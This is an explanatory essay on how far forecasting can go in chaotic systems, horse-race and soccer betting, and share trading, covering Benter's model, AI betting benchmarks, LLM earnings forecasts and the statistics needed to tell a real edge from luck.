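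If Zhang and colleagues are right, a tenfold improvement in measurement would give the agent this kind of advantage for up to five days before each spell of weather. It could repeat the trade all year and in many places, which might be very profitable. But if the agent bet on whether one particular week next season will be cold, it would be barely more likely to win than anyone with a table of past temperatures.

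### What stays predictable

An agent that can't predict the details can still know averages and ranges. A casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but it knows that it earns an average of 5.3 cents per dollar bet on a wheel with 38 pockets. The values in Guinn's example always stay between −2 and 2, and a very rough measurement is enough to establish that. To profit, Kelly's gambler needs only probabilities that are more accurate than those implied by the odds.

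Forecasters now produce such probabilities by running a weather model about 50 times from slightly different starting points. If 40 of the runs bring rain, the chance of rain is roughly 80%. The spread of the runs also shows how predictable the atmosphere currently is. Palmer stresses that the two-week horizon is an average and that it is sometimes longer or shorter. A trader can therefore bet more when the runs agree and stay out when they don't.

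Some parts of the climate also change slowly enough to forecast much further ahead. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a mathematical study of AI weather prediction, applies the limit to fast-changing weather systems and predicts some forecasting skill beyond 14 days for certain variables and regions. The tropical Pacific is one such slow system. In a simplified model of it, *Impact of tropical teleconnections on the long-range predictability of the atmosphere* (2023) found that errors take about seven years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). The state of that ocean shifts the odds of wet and dry seasons elsewhere, so it can inform a bet on a harvest even when the weather on any given day can't be predicted.

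Probabilities can become unpredictable too. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes chaotic systems whose long-run averages drift unpredictably, and others that settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start. A forecaster who relies on past frequencies in such a system may be confidently wrong and lose money betting on them.

### How much chaos limits a superintelligence

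Heninger and Johnson argue that a superintelligence with unlimited thinking power would still be unable to predict some things that matter. It would have to obey the laws of physics, so its measurements would contain some error, and chaos would multiply that error. Their argument answers the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future because it knew every force and the position of every object.

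They accept that such a system could far outperform people at many other tasks. They also note that single neurons can behave chaotically, but that it is still unknown whether tiny disturbances in a brain grow large enough to change what a person does. The argument is therefore strongest for simple physical systems and weaker for the decisions of buyers, voters and managers, which matter more to most prices.

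Guinn goes further, arguing that if intelligence is the ability to predict and plan, and exponentially more knowledge gives only linearly more foresight, then superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at controlling the future. But how far ahead an agent can predict is a poor measure of what its foresight is worth, because even a small gain that rivals lack can earn a lot of money. Guinn concedes that a machine able to predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals could "dominate trading".

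Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has real limits but points out that people may be far from reaching them. Weather forecasting supports this. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take 10^30 years of records, but neural networks now do it well with about 40 years. Sotala also cites a review of human expertise that found good performance among weather forecasters and poor performance among stockbrokers. Forecasters face the same kind of task every day and soon find out whether they were right. Brokers may do badly because they lack such feedback, and a machine could partly make up for that by studying more cases. Another possible reason is that prices already reflect most of what brokers could learn.

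A further objection to the argument from chaos is that people already plan successfully in a chaotic world. They build bridges and run airlines by making plans that don't depend on unpredictable details. Good pinball players do the same when they catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp, instead of letting it bounce among the disks. Chaos would hold a very powerful agent close to the human level only if people had already found most of the regularities in the world, and nobody has shown that they have.

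A trader has an easier task than most planners because it can decline bets it can't forecast. Chaos prevents an agent from winning every bet, but the agent can still get rich on those it can forecast. However, chaos reduces the number of good bets, and the agent can't recover the lost ones by thinking harder.

### Are markets chaotic?

Guinn lists economics and stock-market models among chaotic systems. A model can be chaotic even if the market it describes is not, and Guinn offers no evidence that actual markets are chaotic.

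In the strict sense, a chaotic system follows fixed rules, and its present state determines its future. It is very easy to predict over short periods. Anyone who knows the rule in Guinn's example can calculate the next value almost perfectly, even though the sequence looks random. If share prices worked this way, someone who found the rule could forecast the next few moves very accurately, with accuracy falling at a steady rate after that. Kang's Korean study found no information about the next day's returns in public trading data, which doesn't fit this pattern, though the study tested only one kind of signal.

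Any chaos in the underlying economy would be hard to detect from prices, because competition among traders would remove most of the predictable patterns from them.

Markets also keep receiving outside news, such as court rulings, election results and storms. Meteorologists can run a model of the atmosphere twice from almost the same starting point and measure how fast the two runs separate, but no one can rerun a stock market. Without a measured λ, the horizon formula doesn't give a number of days. Most market outcomes are therefore better described as "uncertain" than "chaotic", except where a price depends on something like next month's weather.

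The difference can favor a good forecaster. In pinball, the agent knows in advance that measuring a thousand times more accurately will let it predict about four more bounces. No such rule applies to the drug trial, because the result depends largely on how the drug acts in patients' bodies, which is already fixed, though no one knows it yet. One new blood test might raise the best possible forecast from 60% to 90%, or it might add nothing.

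## Races and matches: forecasting against good odds

Sports betting is a cleaner test of forecasting than share trading. A race or match is over within hours, everyone learns who won, and the odds show what other people expected. Fama stressed that judging returns on shares requires assuming a normal return for the risk taken, and bets avoid this problem. Someone who keeps winning over thousands of bets has found errors in the odds.

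### What bettors can know before a race

Much of what decides a horse race already exists when betting closes. An agent could in principle learn the horses' past results, their fitness, the weights they carry, the jockeys' records and the condition of the track, as well as things bettors don't usually measure, such as a slight injury that only a scan would show. Other causes arise after the start. A horse may stumble out of the gate or get stuck behind tiring runners. As in pinball, tiny differences early on can decide which gaps are open later, and studying the horses beforehand won't reveal those gaps.

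Forecasters can't easily tell how much of their uncertainty is of each kind. Bill Benter, an American gambler who built a computer model of Hong Kong racing in the 1980s, became convinced that horses ran differently at different temperatures. According to a Bloomberg account quoted in FlowingData's *using statistical models to win almost a 1b in horse race gambling* (2018), he copied years of Hong Kong weather records by hand at an archive in England and entered them into the computer, but they had no effect on the predictions. The model used only about 20 inputs, a tiny fraction of what might influence a horse.

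### When the winners share the stakes

In Hong Kong and at many other racetracks, people bet against each other in a pari-mutuel pool. R. M. Griffith's *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors* (1949) describes the arithmetic. The track collects all the money bet on the winner of a race, keeps a percentage (the "take", then between 7% and 15%), and divides the rest among those who backed the winning horse. If the pool holds P dollars, of which h are on the winner, and the track takes a fraction t, each winning dollar gets back

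(1 − t) × P/h.

A horse's share of the pool, h/P, therefore works as the public's forecast of its chance of winning. Whelan (2026), in *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets*, retells the economist Richard Quandt's argument that the money can't all end up on one horse. If it did, anyone who placed a tiny bet on another horse would collect the whole pool, less the take, when that horse won. Someone would find that bet attractive, and the money would spread out.

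The same mechanism works against a large bettor. Suppose a pool holds $100,000, with $20,000 of it on one horse, and the take is 15%. A winning dollar would get back $4.25. An agent correctly gives the horse a 30% chance, so its edge is 0.30 × 4.25 − 1, or 27.5 cents per dollar. If the agent adds x dollars to the pool, all on this horse, the return on a winning dollar falls to

0.85 × (100,000 + x)/(20,000 + x).

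| Agent's stake | Return on a winning dollar | Expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | $4.23 | $27 |
| $1,000 | $4.09 | $226 |
| $3,400 | $3.76 | $431 |
| $5,000 | $3.57 | $355 |
| $7,400 | $3.33 | −$4 |
| $10,000 | $3.12 | −$650 |

The expected profit peaks at $431, so a bettor with $10 million can't expect to make more from this race than one with $10,000. A pool ten times as large would support ten times the stake and ten times the profit.

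Perfect foresight would raise this limit but not remove it. An agent that knew the horse would win could make at most about $42,400, by betting about $75,000. The other bettors have $80,000 on the losing horses, but the track takes its 15% from all the money bet, including the agent's, so a larger bet would earn less.

Pools also contain errors that anyone can look up. *Parallax and Tax* (2019) found that bets on horses at even money return an average of 85 cents per dollar, while bets on 30–1 long shots return only 63 cents. Economists have explained this by a taste for risk or a tendency to exaggerate small chances. The paper shows that neither is necessary, because the same pattern appears if some bettors believe the odds that the track publishes before betting opens. A bettor can profit from an error in the odds only if it is bigger than the track's take. Knowing about this bias saves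 a bettor 22 cents per dollar, but bets on the favorites still lose 15.

### How Benter's model worked

Benter's system began with a logit model, which turns facts about the horses into chances of winning. Ruth Bolton and Randall Chapman had published one in 1986, in *Searching for Positive Returns at the Track*. Each horse i gets a score V, a weighted sum of its own characteristics and its jockey's, and its chance of winning is

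f(i) = e^V(i) / Σ e^V(j),

where the sum runs over all the horses in the race. In a three-horse race with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chances are 67%, 24% and 9%. A computer chooses the weights that make the actual results of past races as probable as possible.

Bolton and Chapman had data on only 200 races, so they used more of the finishing order than just the winner. The horse that came second beat every horse behind it, so one race can count as several contests. They then tested betting strategies on races they hadn't used to fit the model. The strategy that looked promising avoided long shots and kept bets too small to move the odds.

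A model like this omits much of what the crowd knows. Some bettors have seen the horse limp in the paddock, and others have talked to the stable. When the model gives a horse a far better chance than the public does, the model may have found a bargain, or it may lack a piece of bad news. Benter (2008), in *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*, a reprint of a paper from the 1990s, deals with this by a second logit model, which combines the first model's probability f with the public's probability π:

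c(i) = f(i)^α π(i)^β / Σ f(j)^α π(j)^β.

Past races determine the weights α and β. If the first model added nothing to what the public already knew, α would be close to zero.

As an example of the second step, suppose the model gives three horses chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, while the public gives them 30%, 40% and 30%. With both weights at one half, the combined chance of the first horse is 39.6%. At a take of 15%, a winning $1 bet on it returns $2.83. A bettor who trusted the model alone would expect a profit of 42 cents per dollar and, by Kelly's formula, stake 23% of the bankroll. Under the combined forecast, the expected profit is 12 cents per dollar and the stake is 6.6%. If the combined forecast is right, that bettor is staking more than three times too much and would lose money in the long run, even though the bet has a positive expected profit.

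Benter's paper also describes a way to measure how much a model improves on the public. Let L be the sum of the logarithms of the chances that a forecaster gave to the horses that won. The forecaster's fit is

R² = 1 − L(forecaster)/L(equal chances),

which is 0 for someone who gives every horse the same chance and 1 for someone who is always certain and right. The measure of improvement is the R² of the combined forecast minus that of the public.

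Multiplying this number by the logarithm of the number of horses gives Kelly's growth rate, the average growth per race at odds without a take. For a field of ten, an improvement of only 0.01 would give 0.01 × ln 10 = 0.023, or 2.3% per race. That is the growth rate of someone who wins slightly more than 60% of even-money bets. The take would exceed this gain if the gambler bet on every horse, so Benter had to choose which horses to back. With a take of 15%, a horse with 20% of the pool is worth backing only if its true chance of winning is above 23.5%.

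Besides using fractional Kelly stakes, Benter limited the bets because of their effect on the odds, as Grady and colleagues note.

Benter and a partner, Alan Woods, lost $120,000 with the system in their first Hong Kong season. But Benter's paper reports significant positive results over five years of actual betting, and Chellel (2018), in *The gambler who cracked the horse-racing code*, puts the eventual winnings at close to a billion dollars. Magazines tend to profile winners, and many gamblers with similar ideas have probably lost. Even so, one lucky streak is unlikely to explain profits spread over so many races, and the method explains how Benter could have made them without knowing who would win. His model had to contain some information that the crowd had missed, and he had to avoid betting too much on it.

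### A season of bets by AI models

KellyBench, published in April 2026 by the company General Reasoning, gives AI models a similar task. Each model starts with the equivalent of £100,000 and bets its way through the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League, the top division of English soccer. It gets match records going back to 1993, detailed player statistics from 2008 onward, and a computer on which to build forecasting models. On each matchday it sees bookmakers' final odds and can bet on a match's result or on whether there will be more than 2.5 goals. It receives the results and new statistics before the next matchday.

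The odds include a margin of about 5.3%, so a bettor with no skill loses an average of 5 pence per pound staked. Unlike a racetrack pool, the simulation lets a model bet any part of its bankroll without changing the odds.

Grady and colleagues ran each of five models through the season five times. The last column of the table compares forecasts by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A positive number means that, on the bets it chose to make, the model forecast worse than the odds did.

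| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Log loss minus the market's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | +0.080 |

Only 3 of the 25 runs ended with a profit, and 6 lost everything. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reported on eight systems because the first version of the study included more models. The revised version drops three of the eight from the main results. Two of those three, Grok 4.20 and Arcee Trinity, could barely operate the simulation, and Trinity never placed a bet in two of its three runs.

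The log-loss column matters more than the returns, because a gap in log loss is also a gap in Kelly growth. A gap of 0.016 would cost a full Kelly bettor about 1.6% of the bankroll per bet, even without a bookmaker's margin. GPT-5.4 placed 115 bets on average, enough to leave such a bettor with about 16% of the bankroll. GPT-5.4 kept 92% because it staked far less. In one run it concluded that it had no edge and bet pennies for the rest of the season.

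The season ended before the models' training cutoffs, so their training data may have included some of the results. In one run GPT-5.4 recalled the score of a match before betting on it, but followed its statistical model anyway, as instructed. Such leakage should inflate a model's results, so it can't explain the losses.

### Weak strategy and strong odds

The rules required at least one bet per matchday but allowed bets of a penny, so a model with no edge could have finished the season with almost the same amount of money it started with. Good odds can explain why no model made money on average, but not why four of the five lost more than a tenth of their starting money.

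Many of the losses came from plain mistakes. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for fractional Kelly stakes but never managed to use it, and it ended one run by accidentally betting about £114,000, 98% of its remaining money, on Burnley against Luton. In 8 of the 25 runs the model declared the task finished before the season ended, and in 22 it had no general method for newly promoted teams such as Luton, which had not played in the top division since 1992 and so had no Premier League record. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that its apparent edge on a Burnley match was implausible, but it followed its statistical model and bet anyway. Benter's second step would have pulled such forecasts back toward the odds.

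In 7 runs, the AI model never refitted its statistical model to the new results. Runs that adapted fully lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for those that didn't adapt at all. This comparison overstates the value of adapting, because the AI models that refitted were also better at other things.

Grady and colleagues asked people who had worked at betting funds to draw up a 52-point list of what a good strategy should include. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the five models, at 26.5%. Showing it the list in three further runs raised its score to 55.0% and its average return to −0.7%. This is better evidence that strategy matters, because the model stayed the same, although there were only three runs. Giving it more than 30 research papers on sports betting did not help.

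Better strategy eliminated most of the losses but didn't produce a profit. A person with two years' experience of soccer models and a week for the task scored 73.1% on the same list and made a 5.1% profit. This bettor designed about 260 statistical features, kept fewer than 10 after testing them, and found only 39 bets worth making all season. If the bettor's own probabilities were right, 39 such bets would lose money overall 38% of the time, so the profit is weak evidence that the odds can be beaten with these data.

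The odds also had the advantage of being final, so they could reflect late news about injuries and lineups that the models didn't receive. The models had no tracking data on how players move, either. Powell (2026), reviewing *Accuracy Without Profit*, a study of machine learning and Premier League betting, takes its message to be that beating the bookmakers by enough to cover their margins is exceedingly difficult and "arguably futile". That may be too strong as a general rule, since Benter overcame a racetrack's take. But the Premier League draws far more attention than most sports, and public match statistics are the first thing any competitor would use.

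### The 2026 World Cup

Three groups of researchers had models with web access forecast all 104 matches of the World Cup in June and July 2026. The models were newer than those in KellyBench, and they made their forecasts before the matches were played, so the results could not leak into the forecasts.

Two of the groups measured accuracy mainly by the Brier score. For a soccer match, this is the sum of the squared differences between forecast and outcome over the three possible results. If a forecaster gives the home team a 50% chance, a draw 25% and the visitors 25%, and the home team wins, the score is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always gives each result a one-third chance scores 0.667.

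In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) let four AI agents bet up to $100 of virtual money on each match. The percentages in the fifth column are shares of each agent's bets.

| Forecaster | Top pick right | Brier score | Log loss | Bets against the favorite | Return on stakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66% | 0.4705 | 0.806 | 58% | −18.1% |
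| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 68% | 0.4729 | 0.814 | 36% | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 0.4828 | 0.820 | 14% | +3.7% |
| Grok | 68% | 0.4706 | 0.803 | 5% | +10.3% |
| Betting odds | 68% | 0.4688 | 0.807 | – | – |

No agent beat the odds on the Brier score, though Grok and Claude did slightly better than the odds on log loss. All four agents chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches. Their probabilities also followed the odds closely, with correlations between 0.97 and 0.99. An agent that mostly repeats the odds will score about as well as the odds do and find almost no bets worth making.

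The returns differed because the agents bet differently. Claude cited the odds in every forecast but bet against the favorite more often than not, losing 24% on those bets. ChatGPT and Gemini also lost money when they bet against favorites. Grok gained 33% on such bets, but made only five of them. Someone who had put $100 on the favorite in every match would have won $1,041, a return of 10%, without forecasting anything, because favorites happened to do better in this tournament than their odds implied.

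*WORLDCUP ARENA* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to name a single result for each match. The models chose the bookmaker's favorite in 86% to 90% of matches and were right 63.9% of the time on average. Always choosing the favorite was right 64.4% of the time, and a majority vote of the six models was right 65.4% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also fault the models for predicting only 8 to 14 draws when 27 matches were drawn. This criticism is weaker than it seems, because a draw is rarely the most likely of the three results, and even a perfect forecaster who has to name one result will seldom choose it. The agents in Ding and colleagues' study could give probabilities instead. They gave draws an average chance of about 23%, the same as the odds implied, and 26% of matches were drawn.

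More information about the teams didn't make close matches easier to predict. The models had the most information about each team by the semi-finals, yet only one of their twelve picks was right, compared with 86.5% of picks in the first knockout round. Wang and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on how uneven a match is rather than on how much is known about it. Irreducible uncertainty would produce this pattern, since the winner between two equally strong teams is hard to predict however much is known about them. But there were only two semi-finals, and the favorite won neither.

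*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), which collected 8,736 forecasts from seven models, reports the result most favorable to AI. Two hours before kickoff, Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search had an average Brier score of 0.497, effectively tied with the 0.498 for the final odds with the margin removed. A day before the match, web search improved the models' average score from 0.535 to 0.512. Models with web search also mentioned betting odds far more often in their explanations, so some of the improvement may come from reading the market's forecast. No two models differed by a statistically significant amount, and averaging all seven forecasts barely helped because they were so similar.

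The odds scored 0.469 in one of these studies and 0.498 in the other, on the same 104 matches. Ding and colleagues used opening odds for the knockout rounds, mostly from one bookmaker, while Schröder and colleagues used final odds. That may not fully explain the gap, which is more than ten times as large as the gap between the market and the best agent in either study. The safest reading is that the best models of mid-2026 forecast soccer about as well as the odds. To make money, their forecasts would have to improve on the odds by enough to cover a margin of about 5%, and neither study found a difference nearly that large.

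### Telling skill from luck

The betting returns are even weaker evidence of skill. Suppose someone makes 104 equal bets, each with a 60% chance of winning, at odds of 1.59, which include a margin of about 5%. The expected return is −4.6%. The standard deviation of a single bet's return is 1.59 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.78. Dividing by √104 gives a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points for the average return, so about 95% of such bettors would finish between −20% and +11%. The returns of all four agents in Ding and colleagues' study fall within that range. Three of the agents made money, but bettors with no edge could easily have had the same results.

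KellyBench has the same problem over a longer season. Grady and colleagues simulated new seasons by drawing at random from Claude Opus 4.6's daily results, and about a third of those seasons were profitable, even though the model lost money on average.

It takes a very long time to distinguish a small edge from luck by looking at profits. If a bettor gains an average of 2 cents per dollar on even-money bets, the standard deviation of the average return after n bets is about 1/√n, so it takes 10,000 bets for the edge to be twice the standard deviation. The Premier League has 380 matches a season, so a bettor who made one such bet on every match would need about 26 years. Forecasters can detect an edge sooner by checking their probabilities against the odds, as Benter did, because even the matches they didn't bet on then provide some evidence about their forecasts.

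## Company earnings and share prices

Unlike a bet on a race, a share has no final result that settles its value. Its price depends on the profits the company may earn over decades and on what other investors will pay in the meantime. The closest equivalent to a race result is the earnings report, in which a listed US company states its profit for the past three months. To make money by trading on a report, an agent has to forecast both the profit and how the share price will react to it.

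### What an earnings figure is made of

Suppose a clothing chain will report its January to March results in late April. Anyone can read its past accounts, its managers' public predictions and the forecasts of analysts, who study companies for banks and brokers. Investors usually take the average or median of the analysts' forecasts as the expected profit. The earnings surprise is the difference between the reported profit and the expected profit.

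Other information exists but is private. The chain's computers record each day's sales, its suppliers know what it has ordered, and card companies know what its customers spent. By the middle of April the accountants know the profit almost exactly.

In February, however, part of the figure doesn't exist yet. A cold March may keep shoppers at home, and the managers haven't decided how much value to write off on unsold coats. Someone with access to all existing information would be uncertain only about such future events and decisions, and that uncertainty almost disappears before the report comes out. An outsider faces more uncertainty, because the law generally forbids trading on a company's confidential figures.

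Investors can legally buy some private information. Anonymized records of card spending are a common form of "alternative data", the industry's name for evidence about a company from outside its accounts. Suppose the chain expects sales of $1 billion, the forecast for each of the 13 weeks is typically off by $8 million, and the weekly errors are independent. The typical error for the quarter is then 8 × √13, or $29 million. If an agent has perfect card data for the first nine weeks, more than two thirds of the quarter, only the last four weeks are uncertain. The typical error falls by less than half, to 8 × √4, or $16 million.

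Profit also depends on costs, and card records don't show what the chain paid for cloth or rent. If the expected profit is $50 million and each extra dollar of sales adds 30 cents to it, an error of $16 million in estimated sales becomes an error of $4.8 million in profit, or almost 10%. Real card records cover only a sample of shoppers. Competing funds can buy the same records, so the share price may already reflect them.

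### Language models as analysts

In 2024 a language model appeared to beat professional analysts at forecasting earnings. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024), in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 Turbo the balance sheets and income statements of thousands of companies, without names, dates or accompanying text. They asked it to predict whether each company's earnings would rise or fall the following year.

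| Forecaster | Right about the direction |
| --- | --- |
| Assuming that last year's change continues | 49% |
| Analysts, one month after the accounts | 53% |
| Analysts, six months after the accounts | 57% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, simple instructions | 52% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, told to work step by step like an analyst | 60% |
| Neural network trained for this task | 60% |

Even the best of these forecasters was wrong 40% of the time. Kim and colleagues note that earnings per share behave approximately like a random walk, a series in which past changes are little help in predicting the next one. They also tested buying the shares the model favored and selling short those it didn't, which produced an alpha (excess return) of more than 12% a year.

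The accounts dated from 1968 to 2021, and GPT-4 Turbo's training data covered most of those years, so the model might have identified a company and used information from training about what happened to it next. Kim and colleagues removed the names and dates to prevent this. They also found similar results for the latest year of data, which fell outside the model's training period.

*The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2024) later reported less favorable results. It covered 7,114 earnings releases by 1,000 randomly chosen companies, from the year before and the year after GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2023. GPT-4 Turbo read the text of each release as well as the accounts. Its forecasts came closer to the analysts' accuracy when it picked out the same financial measures as they did, and fell short otherwise. More elaborate instructions, based on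 the professional curriculum for financial analysts, led to the same conclusions.

The second study is the better guide to how much the model could have helped a trader at the time, because about half of its forecasts concerned releases the model couldn't have seen. It doesn't strictly refute the first study, because it covered a different period and gave the model different material.

Li and colleagues also found that the model's accuracy fell after the cutoff, but its stated confidence did not systematically fall. A Kelly bettor who relied on those scores would have staked too much.

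Newer models may do better. In a continuing test, the investment firm Intelligent Alpha gives ten models company filings, analysts' forecasts and up to ten web searches (Bloomberg, carried by ThinkAdvisor, 2026). In the last quarter of 2025, ChatGPT was right about the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time, the best result so far. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often someone would be right by always predicting the more common direction.

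### Forecasting or remembering

Hiding a company's identity can change whether a model trades its shares. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a model only stock codes, past prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from those prices and volumes. With the real codes, the model recommended buying more of one share because it was a "defensive blue-chip", which nothing in the numbers indicated. When the researchers replaced the codes with invented ones and left the numbers unchanged, the model declined to trade in all 25 trials.

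*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) looks for leakage in the forecasts themselves. It measures how strongly a model seems to remember each case and checks whether its forecasts are more accurate for the cases it remembers. In one application, Llama-3.3-70B predicted the next day's share returns from news headlines. Its measured recall fell sharply for dates after its training cutoff in December 2023, and in the 2024 data the link between recall and accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

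*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares a trading strategy based on the model's currency forecasts with a portfolio built entirely from the model's memory of past currency returns. If the strategy earns no more than this portfolio, memory could explain the whole profit.

*MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites an earlier project, FINSABER, which found that much of the alpha reported for language models in trading disappeared after it controlled for leakage and for survivorship bias, the error of testing only on companies still in business.

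A subtler kind of leakage remains even if a model can't identify the company. Li and colleagues point out that the model may have learned methods of analysis that nobody had developed when the accounts came out. Its forecasts for 1990, for example, could draw on methods known in 2023 but not available to analysts at the time. A trader can't repeat that advantage, because it would require methods that haven't been developed yet.

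### Tomorrow's front page

An agent can know a company's earnings in advance and still not know how the share price will react. Suppose the clothing chain's profit is 10% above the analysts' forecasts, but traders with card data had already bid up the share price because they expected 15%. The price falls when the company reports its profit. An agent that forecast the profit exactly and bought shares because of that forecast loses money.

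Victor Haghani, who had earlier run the coin-tossing experiment, and James White tested how much early news is worth. Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn’t Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes how they gave $50 each to 118 young adults trained in finance and showed them front pages of the *Wall Street Journal* from 15 days between 2008 and 2022. A player who saw Wednesday's paper could trade at Monday's closing prices and sell at Tuesday's. Haghani and White blacked out anything that revealed the day's market prices.

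Players could bet on or against the US share market and 30-year government bonds, with positions of up to 50 times their capital in each. All the days came from the more volatile half of trading days, and two thirds of them had an employment report or a Federal Reserve announcement.

| | Right about the direction | Average final wealth, as a multiple of the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 118 players | 51.5% | 1.03 |
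| Five veteran traders | 63% | 2.3 |
| A simple rule based on the headlines | 58% for shares, 64% for bonds | 2.4 |
| Price moves known in advance, largest possible bets | 100% | 70,575 |

About 45% of the players lost money and 16% lost everything. Payouts were capped at $100, which a fifth of the players reached, so the average leaves out whatever the luckiest would have made above that. On about 30% of the days they traded, players took positions of more than 20 times their capital, large enough for a 5% move against them to wipe out the account. They didn't bet more when they were more likely to be right.

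The veterans, who included the founder of a large hedge fund and the head of trading at a big bank, passed up about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily on a few. All five made money. On Kelly's even-money bets, being right 63% of the time is worth about 0.05 bits per bet, about 75 times as much as being right 51.5% of the time.

The veterans' record is weak evidence, though. They all traded the same 15 days, so there were only 30 price moves to predict, and random guessing gets at least 19 right about 10% of the time. The headline rule came after the results, so hindsight may have improved it.

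The last row of the table comes from six people who played an online version repeatedly, memorized every price move and then bet the maximum. The gap between 2.3 and 70,575 reflects the difference between knowing the news and knowing the prices. A superhuman reader of front pages would presumably beat the veterans, but it couldn't come close to the last row unless the news on the page almost completely determined the price moves.

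### Trading on stolen earnings reports

A criminal case provides a test with better information and much more money. Between 2010 and 2015, a group of traders obtained companies' earnings releases hours before publication, from hackers who had stolen them from three newswires, the firms that distribute such releases. Each company generally used a single newswire, and the hackers had access to different newswires at different times. *Price Revelation from Insider Trading* (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2019) used this as a natural experiment, comparing companies whose releases the traders might have had with companies whose releases were safe.

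Companies usually sent their releases to the newswire by early afternoon and published them after the market closed. When the thieves had access, share prices in those afternoon hours predicted the coming surprise much better than usual, and the overnight reaction to the published news was 15% smaller. If a report would normally lift a share from $50 to $55 overnight, about 75 cents of that rise would already have happened by the close.

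The effect on prices appeared only in shares that institutions held widely and at least five analysts followed. The Rotman School, where two of the economists worked, says the traders preferred larger companies with strong analyst coverage. Such shares are easier to trade quickly, and the company's expected profit is better known, so a trader can tell more reliably whether the news is a surprise. In the published version of the study, Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2022) add that the traders used the wording of the releases as well as the figures.

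The group made more than $100 million in total, and several trades each made over $1 million within two days. According to Elm Wealth, the traders were still wrong fairly often. US authorities charged more than 20 people.

This is far more than most inside traders make, but small compared with what the claimed 2% a day would produce. At that rate, a $1 million account would pass $100 million in 233 trading days, while this group took about five years with information that no lawful forecaster could match. The information could have earned more than the group made from it. Most of the traders used personal brokerage accounts, and they presumably held back to avoid notice. They also had only a few hours to trade, and their buying was already moving prices.

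### How long it takes to prove an edge

An agent that can't see tomorrow's news has to learn from past returns, which contain very little signal. The usual measure of that signal is the Sharpe ratio, S, which is the average annual return above that of a riskless deposit, divided by the standard deviation of annual returns. A fund that beats the deposit by an average of 8% a year, with a standard deviation of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

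As with bets, averaging over n independent years divides the standard deviation by √n. The t-statistic is the average return divided by this smaller figure:

t = S × √n.

Researchers often treat a t-statistic of 2 as reasonable evidence of a real effect, since luck alone produces a value that high only about 2% of the time. A trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has an expected t-statistic of 2 only after 16 years, and even then half of such traders will be below 2.

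| Sharpe ratio | Days with a gain | Years until t = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 50.6% | 64 |
| 0.5 | 51.3% | 16 |
| 1 | 52.5% | 4 |
| 2 | 55.0% | 1 |
| 3.2 | 58.0% | 0.4 |

The second column assumes that daily returns follow a bell curve. Checking the account daily instead of yearly doesn't shorten the wait. It provides 252 times as many observations, but the ratio of average gain to standard deviation is √252 times smaller for daily returns than for yearly ones, so 252 times as many observations are needed.

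The last row corresponds to 2% a day. For small, frequent bets, Kelly staking gives a growth rate of about S²/2 a year above the riskless rate, where S is the Sharpe ratio. A gain of 2% a day is an annual growth rate of 252 × ln 1.02, or about 5, which requires a Sharpe ratio of about 3.2. It would take less than five months to distinguish such an agent's results from luck. The long waits apply to the modest edges that an agent is more likely to find in heavily traded shares.

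The market can also change in sixteen years as competitors copy a strategy, fees fall, and regulators write new rules, so a pattern may disappear before anyone has established that it existed.

Studying many shares at once helps less than it seems to, because shares rise and fall together. If the returns of 300 shares have an average correlation of 0.3 with each other, their average is as uncertain as the average of only

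300/(1 + 299 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3

independent shares. Analysts can recover some of the lost evidence by subtracting the movements that shares have in common and studying what remains.

Earnings forecasts are easier to check. If an agent correctly predicts 55% of 1,000 independent earnings surprises in a single quarter, its score is 3.2 standard deviations above chance. That would be good evidence that it can forecast earnings, but not that it can make money from the forecasts.

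### False discoveries

A trader who tests enough strategies will find one that worked in the past. If someone tests 100 worthless rules for picking shares, and the results are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one will have a t-statistic above 2. With 1,000 worthless rules and five years of data, the best will have a t-statistic of about 3.2 on average, which gives an apparent Sharpe ratio of about 1.4. Many professional investors would be very happy with that ratio, but the rule will earn nothing on average from then on.

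The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence when more rules are tested. Keeping the chance of any false discovery among 1,000 rules at 5% means raising the threshold for t from 2 to about 3.9. A rule with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would need about 61 years of data to reach that threshold.

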